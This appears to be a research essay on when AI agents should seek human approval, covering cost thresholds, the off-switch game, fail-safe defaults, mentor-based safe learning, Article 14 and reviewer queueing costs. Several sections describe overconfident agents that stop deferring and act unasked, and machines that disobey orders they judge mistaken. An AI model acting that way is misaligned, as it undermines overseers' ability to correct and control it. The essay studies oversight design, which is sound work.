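½ × [k + 0 × (1 − r)H] + ½ × [k + 0.02 × (1 − r)H] = k + 0.01 × (1 − r)H

This equals the first agent's expected loss. The expected loss from going ahead is also the same for both agents, at 0.01 × (1 − m)H. Both losses are linear in p, so their averages depend only on the mean of p, however spread out an agent's beliefs are. In a single decision with linear losses, the two agents should make the same choice, and the second agent's ignorance is no reason for extra caution.

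The argument concerns uncertainty about the value of p, which is separate from uncertainty about whether this particular deletion will do harm, since p already measures that. The off-switch game depends on the second kind of uncertainty. It is a formal model in which a machine unsure of its plan's value gains by letting a person veto the plan.

People may still be right to feel that vague risks deserve more care, because the mean can be much higher than the best guess. Suppose an agent's best guess is that 1 deletion in 10,000 does harm, but it sees a 10% chance that the figure is 1 in 100. The mean is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011, which is above the 0.0008 threshold for severe harm even though the best guess is far below it. An agent that reports only its best guess would go ahead when it should ask.

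### What does favour caution

The simplest reason to depart from the agent's own estimate is that it is biased. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for abstaining. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, for instance because similar examples went both ways, or it may be novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. A model may estimate p quite well when similar examples went both ways, but its estimate for a novel case could be badly wrong. A separate filter can catch novel cases by measuring how far they are from the training data, without using the model's confidence.

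Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A team could similarly lower the threshold for asking a person about the kinds of action where the agent has underestimated harm. If the agent has tended to overestimate harm, correcting its estimates would mean asking less often.

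Uncertainty about p does favour asking when the reply can improve later decisions. In the severe case with an attentive reviewer, suppose the agent is 95% sure that the team never needs its old branches, so that p = 0, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the team keeps drafts in them, so that p = 0.01. The mean is 0.0005, which is below the threshold, and asking about a single deletion loses 2 on average. But suppose 100 similar deletions are coming and the user's reply would reveal whether the team keeps drafts there. If it does, asking about each later deletion saves 55, or 5,500 in all. A 5% chance of saving 5,500 is worth 275, which is much more than the average loss of 2 from asking the first time. An agent that already knew p was exactly 0.0005 would learn nothing from the reply, so it would not get this benefit.

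An agent that never asks may never find out that it is wrong. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that either answers a question or passes it to an expert, and learns whether its own answer was right only when it passes the question on. If a few lucky answers lead the system to overestimate its accuracy, it stops deferring and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. It starts by assuming that the model is always wrong and becomes less pessimistic as the experts' verdicts come in. The experts in this study never make mistakes, though, and a system that learned from inattentive reviewers would partly learn their errors.

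The formula partly accounts for irreversible loss, since a harm that nobody can undo has a low m and often a high H. But it omits the value of being able to decide later with more information. An agent that leaves the branches alone today can still delete them next week, when a colleague may have returned from holiday and explained what they are for. Waiting is worth more when the agent expects to learn something in the meantime, so uncertainty favours caution here too. If nothing new is likely to turn up, waiting loses this benefit.

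Sharing a reviewer, by contrast, raises the threshold for asking. Saketos and colleagues have their system defer only when the expected loss from an error exceeds the full penalty for adding a question to the queue, including the delay to later questions. Suppose each waiting question adds a penalty of 1 per round and the experts clear one every two rounds on average. By their formula for clearing a queue, the waiting penalty for adding a question is 2 when the queue is empty and 22 when it holds ten. With a base penalty of 5 included, the threshold probability of severe harm would rise from about 0.0012 for the empty queue to 0.0045 for the queue of ten.

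*When Should AI Agents Ask?* reaches the stronger result that when several agents share one person, no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can be optimal, because the right order depends on what else is waiting. A policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had 18% to 31% lower costs than three standard rules, averaged over 864 simulated cases. A reviewer's catch rate may also fall as requests pile up, which would lower r while the queue raises k.

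A team that cannot estimate what its reviewer's time is worth can instead start from how many actions the reviewer can check. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper already covered a machine that may abstain on only a limited share of cases. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit is still a threshold on expected loss. The team sends the riskiest actions to the reviewer and sets the threshold so that the reviewer has time for every action above it.

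### Three rules for choosing a default

Calculating expected cost requires a value for p, but an unclassified action may have no estimate that anyone trusts. Minimax regret and precaution are two decision rules that don't require p.

Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice, given how things turned out. Under minimax regret, an agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete the branches on the shared server, with H = 10,000, r = 0.8, m = 0.2 and k = 5. If the deletion is harmful, the average loss is 2,005 from asking and 8,000 from going ahead, so going ahead has a regret of 5,995. If it is harmless, the loss is 5 from asking and zero from going ahead, so asking has a regret of 5. Asking has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent asks.

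In general, minimax regret favours asking when H(r − m) is more than twice k. Expected cost gives the same condition when p is one half, so a team that uses minimax regret is treating every unclassified deletion as if it had an even chance of doing harm.

A precautionary rule requires a person to approve any action that could do severe harm that nobody can count on reversing, however unlikely the harm is. Developers often combine this rule with a probability threshold. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it exceeds a spending limit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, likewise has one trigger for low confidence and another for irreversible side effects. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code has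 a stricter version, which the company calls "hard denies". Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must run the command personally or leave the mode that uses the classifier.

The table applies the three rules to versions of the branch deletion, with k = 5 and r = 0.8 unless stated.

| Situation | Expected cost | Minimax regret | Precaution |
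|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps the only copy (H = 10,000, m = 0.2), p = 0.01 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| The same, but p = 0.0001 | Go ahead | Ask | Ask |
| The same, with p = 0.01 but an inattentive reviewer (r = 0.136) | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |
| Recoverable with some effort (H = 50, m = 0.2), p = 0.01 | Go ahead | Ask | Go ahead |
| The same, but p = 0.3 | Ask | Ask | Go ahead |

Minimax regret and expected cost lead to different decisions when harm is possible but unlikely. At p = 0.01, minimax regret leads the agent to ask about deleting recoverable branches, even though asking has the higher expected cost. No amount of evidence that deletions are usually safe would change this, which is a serious weakness in a rule for setting a permanent default.

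The precautionary rule fails differently, because it can send the deletion to an inattentive reviewer who catches less than weaker oversight would have caught. If the team then relaxes its later checks because a person has signed off, asking makes the outcome worse. The rule also does nothing about small, recoverable, frequent harms, as in the last row.

Precaution does have a practical advantage, which is that even an overconfident agent triggers it. If p really is 0.0001, asking about 1,000 of the deletions in the second row of the table costs 5,000 and prevents 600 of expected harm, for a net loss of 4,400. If p is ten times higher, the same questions prevent 6,000 of expected harm, for a net gain of 1,000. If p is a hundred times higher, the net gain is 55,000. All three results assume an attentive reviewer (r = 0.8).

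## What is the case for defaulting to stronger oversight?

Choosing a default by expected cost requires an estimate of the risk. The main arguments for a stronger default are meant to rely less on that estimate. They come from computer security, game theory, learning theory and the law.

### Fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it.

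Their argument assumes that designers will make mistakes, since nobody can think through every case in a large system. If the system refuses by default, a mistake usually locks out someone who needs access. That person complains, and the designers fix the rule. If the system allows by default, a mistake usually lets in someone who should not have access, and this may go unnoticed because everything still works for everyone else.

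The same asymmetry applies to an agent's default. Suppose a team's rules don't mention the shared server. If the agent needs approval for any action the rules don't cover, it asks before deleting an obviously unused branch, and the annoyed user adds a rule. If it doesn't need approval, it may delete a branch that a colleague still needs, and the team may not find out for months.

How quickly someone notices a mistake matters even when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a needless question and a wrong deletion each do 5 units of harm, and the gap in the rules causes one or the other every week. If a user adds a rule after the third needless question, the total harm is 15. If nobody notices the wrong deletions for half a year, the total is 130.

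But the analogy with access control is imperfect. A computer can refuse access without involving anyone, while requiring approval by default sends the action to a person, who may approve it by mistake. That mistake is as easy to miss as a wrongly granted permission, and the recorded approval may discourage people from checking again. Users who tire of needless questions may also allow every deletion or turn off the permission checks. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem with another of their principles, psychological acceptability, which is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

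A defender of strong defaults can reply that developers should make narrow exceptions easy to add, such as a rule that lets the agent delete merged branches on the user's own machine. If an exception is too broad, a colleague can still find it in the settings file and tighten it. This is a good reply if the agent's needless questions are rare enough for users to deal with one at a time, but it doesn't help much if there are hundreds a day.

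A team could also try to catch wrong deletions under weaker oversight by recording every action and reading the record. Saltzer and Schroeder called this compromise recording and thought it suited computers poorly, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the traces. A team can now keep an agent's log where the agent can't alter it, but somebody still has to spot the one wrong deletion among many right ones. The argument for a fail-safe default is therefore weak for file edits, which are easy to check and undo, but much stronger for permanent actions whose effects nobody notices at first.

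### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that an agent can have its own reason to let a person stop it. They model a machine that works for a person but is unsure what the person wants. The machine has a plan whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, while the machine has only a range of guesses. It has three options:

- **Act.** The machine carries out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
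- **Defer.** The machine proposes the plan and waits. The person either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the machine off, for a value of 0.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.

A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to them is worth the average of max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

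Suppose deleting the old branches has a 0.9 probability of tidying the server, worth +10, and a 0.1 probability of losing a colleague's work, worth −60.

| Option | If the plan is good (0.9) | If the plan is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −60 | 3 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational person | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting, because the person stops the plan only when it is bad.

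### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are not perfectly rational. Let a be the probability that the person judges correctly, and assume for now that it is the same for good and bad plans. Then

value of deferring = 0.9 × a × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − a) × 60 = 15a − 6

This is more than the 3 from acting only when a exceeds 0.6. If the person decides by coin toss, deferring is worth 1.5 and the machine should act. The game also ignores the loss from asking a question, which the cost threshold described earlier includes. If asking lowers the payoff by 1.5, the person must be right more than 70% of the time.

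The figure of 0.6 applies only if the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad plans. Deferring is better than acting when the harm prevented (6 times the catch rate) exceeds the value lost to wrong refusals (9 times the share of good plans refused). A reviewer who refuses only 3% of good plans needs to catch just 4.5% of the bad ones. If that reviewer catches 13.6%, the rate used earlier for an inattentive reviewer, deferring gains about 0.55 per question. A reviewer who approves almost everything can therefore be slightly better than none, but the gain may be worth less than the reviewer's time.

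Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability of approval is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the person in the example approves the good plan 73% of the time and the bad plan only 0.25% of the time, so deferring is worth about 6.6. This assumption makes sense if the person can see how much is at stake, but it is generous to reviewers who can't. Someone reading a list of branch names, for example, may not know that one branch holds the only copy of a colleague's work.

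If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², there is a formula for the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options:

advantage of deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. The last term uses the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring therefore helps most when the machine is very unsure and the person can tell good plans from bad ones. If approval does not depend on the plan's value, responsiveness is zero and deferring gains nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the machine's beliefs and the person's errors, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

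Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person at all. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler couldn't judge a problem with its driving.

### Agents that are too sure

A more serious problem for the argument is that an agent loses its reason to defer as it becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −60, but the agent's estimate of the probability of the bad outcome varies.

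| Agent's estimate of the chance of harm | Expected value of acting | How often the person must be right for deferring to look better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | More than 60% |
| 1% | 9.3 | More than 94% |
| 0.1% | 9.93 | More than 99.4% |
| 0 | 10 | Never better; equal only at 100% |

This is harmless if the agent's confidence is justified. But suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, the agent estimates it at 1%, and the person is right 80% of the time. Deferring is then worth 6 and acting 3, but the agent estimates 7.8 for deferring and 9.3 for acting, so it acts. This kind of error is a realistic worry because the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident.

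Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants is more willing to defer, but past a certain point it produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

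A fixed default avoids this difficulty because it applies however confident the agent is. The developer then has to do the off-switch calculation for the agent, using a realistic estimate of how often the reviewer will be right. The game gives a good reason to build in an approval step, but only where a competent reviewer is available.

### Should an agent always obey?

Even after an agent has asked, it might do better by ignoring a bad answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. One version always obeys, while another estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate.

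One objection to strong oversight is that a machine that must always obey can't correct a person's mistakes. Always obeying is best if the person never errs, but if the person sometimes errs, a machine that correctly infers their preferences does better by occasionally disobeying. In the long run, it gains more from disobeying a more error-prone person.

The advantage depends on whether the machine has a good model of what the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, the researchers varied how many features of an action the machine considered. When it considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than a machine that always obeyed. When it left out relevant features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

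Suppose an agent cleaning up a project's code branches judges them only by their age and whether their changes are already part of the main project. If the user says "leave those three alone" because a client may ask for them, the agent can't represent that reason, so the order looks to it like a mistake. An agent that allowed for reasons it hadn't considered would be more likely to leave the branches alone.

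Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The machine obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its method of inferring preferences can account for them. If the method often can't, the machine probably has a poor model of the person, so it keeps obeying. This improved results when the model lacked important features and did no harm otherwise. The researchers want machines eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

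In this model, the agent receives orders at every step, and they burden no one. The results therefore support an agent accepting a refusal, but they don't show when it should interrupt someone to ask for permission.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can't safely learn by trial and error if some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a supervisor, whom they call a mentor, for help.

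In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse a simpler version. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

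The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Ideally, both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help would approach zero as the number of steps grows.

The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one reveals nothing about the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain.

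To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues need three main assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** It comes from a known class of policies that an agent could learn if no error were catastrophic.
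- **The agent can recognise unfamiliar situations.** It can measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has already asked about.

The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices from the answers it receives, including answers to occasional random checks. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar situation in which it asked and the mentor chose the same action. It goes ahead if that situation is close enough and asks if not. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. An agent that has often asked about merged branches could delete another one unsupervised, but it would ask about its first release branch even if it were confident in its prediction.

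Under these assumptions, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to settings where the agent's actions affect which situations come next and it also has to do its job well. The agent still performs nearly as well as the mentor in the long run.

However, the agent may have to ask very often. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Dividing by T gives the bound as a share of steps, which shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table sets all other factors to 1, so it shows the trend in this share but doesn't predict how often a real agent would ask.

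| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over 10,000 steps | Share over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% |

With ten dimensions, halving the share would take about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The researchers suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. A team's past approvals might serve as that data.

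The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor will be about as dangerous as the mentor. The 2024 paper recommends that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests avoiding applications for which no such mentor exists. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, a mentor in these models also shows the agent what to do. A user who refuses a deletion, for example, may leave the agent to find an alternative by itself.

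*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. It considers a very broad range of hypotheses about the world and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates that a step is risky. The paper proves that the agent's own decisions won't trigger any event that is simple enough to describe before a mentor has triggered it. This guarantee is again relative to the mentors, and the paper leaves to future work a version that a computer could run. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. The agent learns by acting only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which means staying close to familiar situations.

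These results support strong oversight by default for new kinds of action, and a gradual move to weaker oversight as the agent collects answers. They are little help in judging how quickly a team could safely make that move, because the speed depends on how well the agent can recognize when a kind of action is new.

### Accountability and Article 14

Requiring approval also creates a record of who decided. If the agent asks before deleting a colleague's branch and the user agrees, the team knows who gave permission and what that person saw before agreeing. If the agent deletes the branch without asking, the user can say they only wanted the repository tidied, and the developer can say the agent followed the user's instruction.

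The name on an approval record can be misleading, though. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A reviewer who has two seconds to approve a command they can't read is in this position. Approval improves accountability only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to refuse.

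European law addresses these conditions more directly than it addresses approval. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

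- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it operates;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

A system could comply with Article 14 without a person approving each action, as long as its supervisors can understand it and step in. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

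Prior approval may still be the most practical way to comply when an action is irreversible. A supervisor can't override a rejection letter after the applicant has read it, and a stop button is little use if the action takes a fraction of a second. The legal argument, like the security argument, is therefore strongest for irreversible actions.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. An agent that tidies up code branches would not normally count as high-risk.

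### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish norms for their models, which cover some cases that law and software settings leave open. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, directs Claude models not to take high-stakes actions on their own that the people they work for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. An agent that follows this norm can't assume a high-stakes action is allowed just because no rule forbids it.

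The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and encourages Claude to avoid this by, for example, posing a question while continuing with other work or making a choice that someone can easily reverse later. It calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then. If another AI agent without the authority to approve an action passes on an approval, such as "the user is fine with deleting the branches", Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved rather than as the approval itself.

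The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* takes a similar approach. A model should stay within the scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which can include when to pause for approval. It should avoid unauthorised side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should err on the side of caution and try to minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

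In ordinary conversation, the *Model Spec* says the model should usually attempt the task without asking questions first and mention what further information would help, unless the request is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. For example, the model can write a short birthday poem without asking about the recipient, since the user can ask for another version.

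Under either company's norms, an agent should list the old branches without asking but check with the user before deleting them from the shared server. The model still has to judge which actions are destructive and which the user would object to, and it can be wrong about either.

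## How does asking by default slow the work?

When an agent asks before deleting branches, the delay may be only a minute if the user is at the keyboard. It is longer if the user is elsewhere, and longer still if one person answers for several agents, because the agents then have to wait their turn. The default affects the total delay by changing how often agents ask.

### Agents that stop until someone answers

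Suppose an agent works for six minutes, then asks a question and waits for the answer, which the reviewer needs one minute to give. If there is only one agent and the reviewer starts on the question immediately, each cycle lasts seven minutes, and the agent spends a seventh of its time waiting.

Each agent needs one minute of the reviewer's attention in every seven, so seven agents take up all of it, even if their questions never coincide. With ten agents, the reviewer can still give only 60 answers an hour, or six per agent. Each agent therefore has a ten-minute cycle in which it works for six minutes, gets its answer in one, and waits for three while the reviewer deals with other agents. With N agents, where N is at least seven, each cycle lasts N minutes, and each agent waits for N − 7 of them.

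Each answer lets an agent work for six minutes, so 60 answers an hour allow 360 minutes of work, as much as six agents would do without stopping. Using seven, ten or fourteen agents does not raise that total.

Real questions arrive at irregular intervals, so the right-hand columns below assume that working times and answering times vary randomly around the same averages. Both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are occasional.

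| Agents | Answers per hour, regular timing | Wait per cycle, regular timing | Answers per hour, random timing | Wait per cycle, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 0 min | 32 | 0.5 min |
| 7 | 60 | 0 min | 49 | 1.6 min |
| 10 | 60 | 3 min | 57 | 3.5 min |
| 14 | 60 | 7 min | 60 | 7.0 min |

When agents ask at random times, seven of them get only 49 answers an hour, because their questions sometimes coincide and at other times the reviewer has nothing to answer. Agents therefore start losing time well before the reviewer is fully occupied.

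### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before coding agents. They call the number of robots one person can run effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two quantities in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is roughly how long the person then spends on it.

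fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

With a neglect time of six minutes and an interaction time of one minute, fan-out is seven, as above. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how far an operator can support other robots in the time one robot leaves free.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time, without adding one. This gives six for an agent that does nothing while it waits. They estimated fan-out by giving a user more robots than anyone could handle and measuring the average number active. The two formulas are consistent because a reviewer who serves seven agents keeps six of them working at any moment.

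A default that leads an agent to ask every 30 minutes instead of every six raises the fan-out from 7 to 31. But a higher fan-out doesn't always mean more output because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time. If a coding agent took twelve minutes to do six minutes' work, its fan-out would rise from 7 to 13, but the team would produce no more than before.

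Interaction time may also grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect choosing and recalling to take longer with more robots. If each answer took 1.5 minutes with ten agents, the reviewer could give only 40 an hour, and the ten agents together would do a third less work than seven did.

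Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while queued behind another drone, 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier scenario and 72% in the harder one.

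Accounting for waiting time reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% was for a version in which the computer armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). Weaker oversight therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but an agent's question can easily go unnoticed in a window nobody is looking at.

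If a reviewer takes an extra minute to notice each question and does nothing useful in that minute, the fan-out in the coding example falls from seven to four. When an agent waits in a queue, however, the reviewer is answering another agent. Cummings and Mitchell's formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, so it underestimates fan-out when agents queue. In the ten-agent example, with its three-minute wait, the formula gives a fan-out of 2.5, although the reviewer keeps six agents working.

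### Requests that keep arriving

An agent that stops to wait for an answer can't ask anything else, so ten of these agents can never have more than ten questions waiting. The number has no such limit when agents submit a finished change for approval and start on the next one, or when a company starts new agents on a schedule, because requests then arrive whether or not anyone has answered the earlier ones.

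The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that answering times vary exponentially around their average, and that one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival. Nobody withdraws a request, and the results are averages over a long period. If the reviewer can answer μ requests an hour and λ arrive, then

mean time from request to answer = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

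This holds only when λ is less than μ. The table uses a reviewer who can answer 60 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 60 or more | No stable average: the backlog keeps growing |

At 50 requests an hour, the reviewer has about ten minutes of each hour free, yet requests wait an average of six minutes for an answer. The free minutes come when no requests are waiting, and the reviewer can't save them for later. When several requests arrive together, the queue takes a while to clear.

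The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every answer took exactly one minute, the mean times would be 3.5 minutes at 50 requests an hour and 15.5 minutes at 58. The average reaches 30 minutes only after days of continuous operation, so a team that clears its queue every evening would have shorter waits. Under any of these assumptions, waits rise steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity.

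This means that a few needless questions can cause long delays when a reviewer is busy. In the M/M/1 model, going from 58 requests an hour to 50 removes 14% of the questions but cuts the mean time by 80%. Each extra request also delays those behind it, and adds an average of μ ÷ (μ − λ)² hours of waiting in total. That is 36 minutes at 50 requests an hour, of which six are the request's own, and 15 hours at 58. As explained earlier, this delay to other agents raises the threshold for asking.

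### A power cut in San Francisco

A single event can lead many systems to ask at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for assistance rose well above their usual number and replies slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as congestion, so fewer than 1,593 came from waiting for an assistant.

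According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed the cars, and was adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. These are the company's own accounts, but they describe the familiar problem of a default that a few cars could follow easily staying in place while the fleet grew.

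Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles each. If every vehicle were on the road and each request took a minute, cars would have to average at least 42 minutes of driving between requests for the assistants to keep up. The real interval isn't public. Seven driverless-vehicle companies replied to a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

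### What the averages hide

The one-minute answer in these examples covers only reading the question and replying. A programmer who is writing code has to put it aside, recall what the agent was doing, and afterwards find their place again. Cummings and Mitchell discuss this switching cost but could not measure it, because they couldn't tell from cursor movements when a person had understood the new problem. If switching adds two minutes to each one-minute answer, the fan-out falls from seven to three. A programmer with three agents would then spend the whole day answering them.

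Average waiting times also hide the rare question that stops work for hours. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article that Anthropic published about its customers, quotes an engineer at the driverless-technology company Nuro who started an agent at 10 pm. It worked until 5 am and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped to ask a question at 10:06, it would have done nothing until someone came in the next morning. If a team answers 50 questions in a minute each during the day and one question waits ten hours overnight, the average wait is about 13 minutes, which is much longer than the daytime waits and much shorter than the overnight one.

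An agent that continues with other work while it waits stays busy, but this doesn't give the reviewer any more time. If ten agents each ask one question per six minutes of work and never stop to wait, they send 100 questions an hour to a reviewer who can answer 60. The backlog grows by 40 questions an hour, and the agents eventually run out of work that doesn't depend on an answer.

Batching can also help the reviewer, who has to recall the agent's task only once. If an agent saves up three questions over 18 minutes of work and the reviewer answers all three in two minutes, the fan-out rises from seven to ten. But the agent must be able to do those 18 minutes of work safely without the answers. It can leave a deletion until the end, but if it doesn't know which database to write to, it probably has to ask before continuing.

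### Measured effects on output

Anthropic reports that, among organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans, users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. In this mode, an automated reviewer replaces most requests for permission. An effect of this size is plausible, because removing every question in the example with a single agent and an attentive user would raise output by about 17%, and the gain would be larger if the user replied more slowly.

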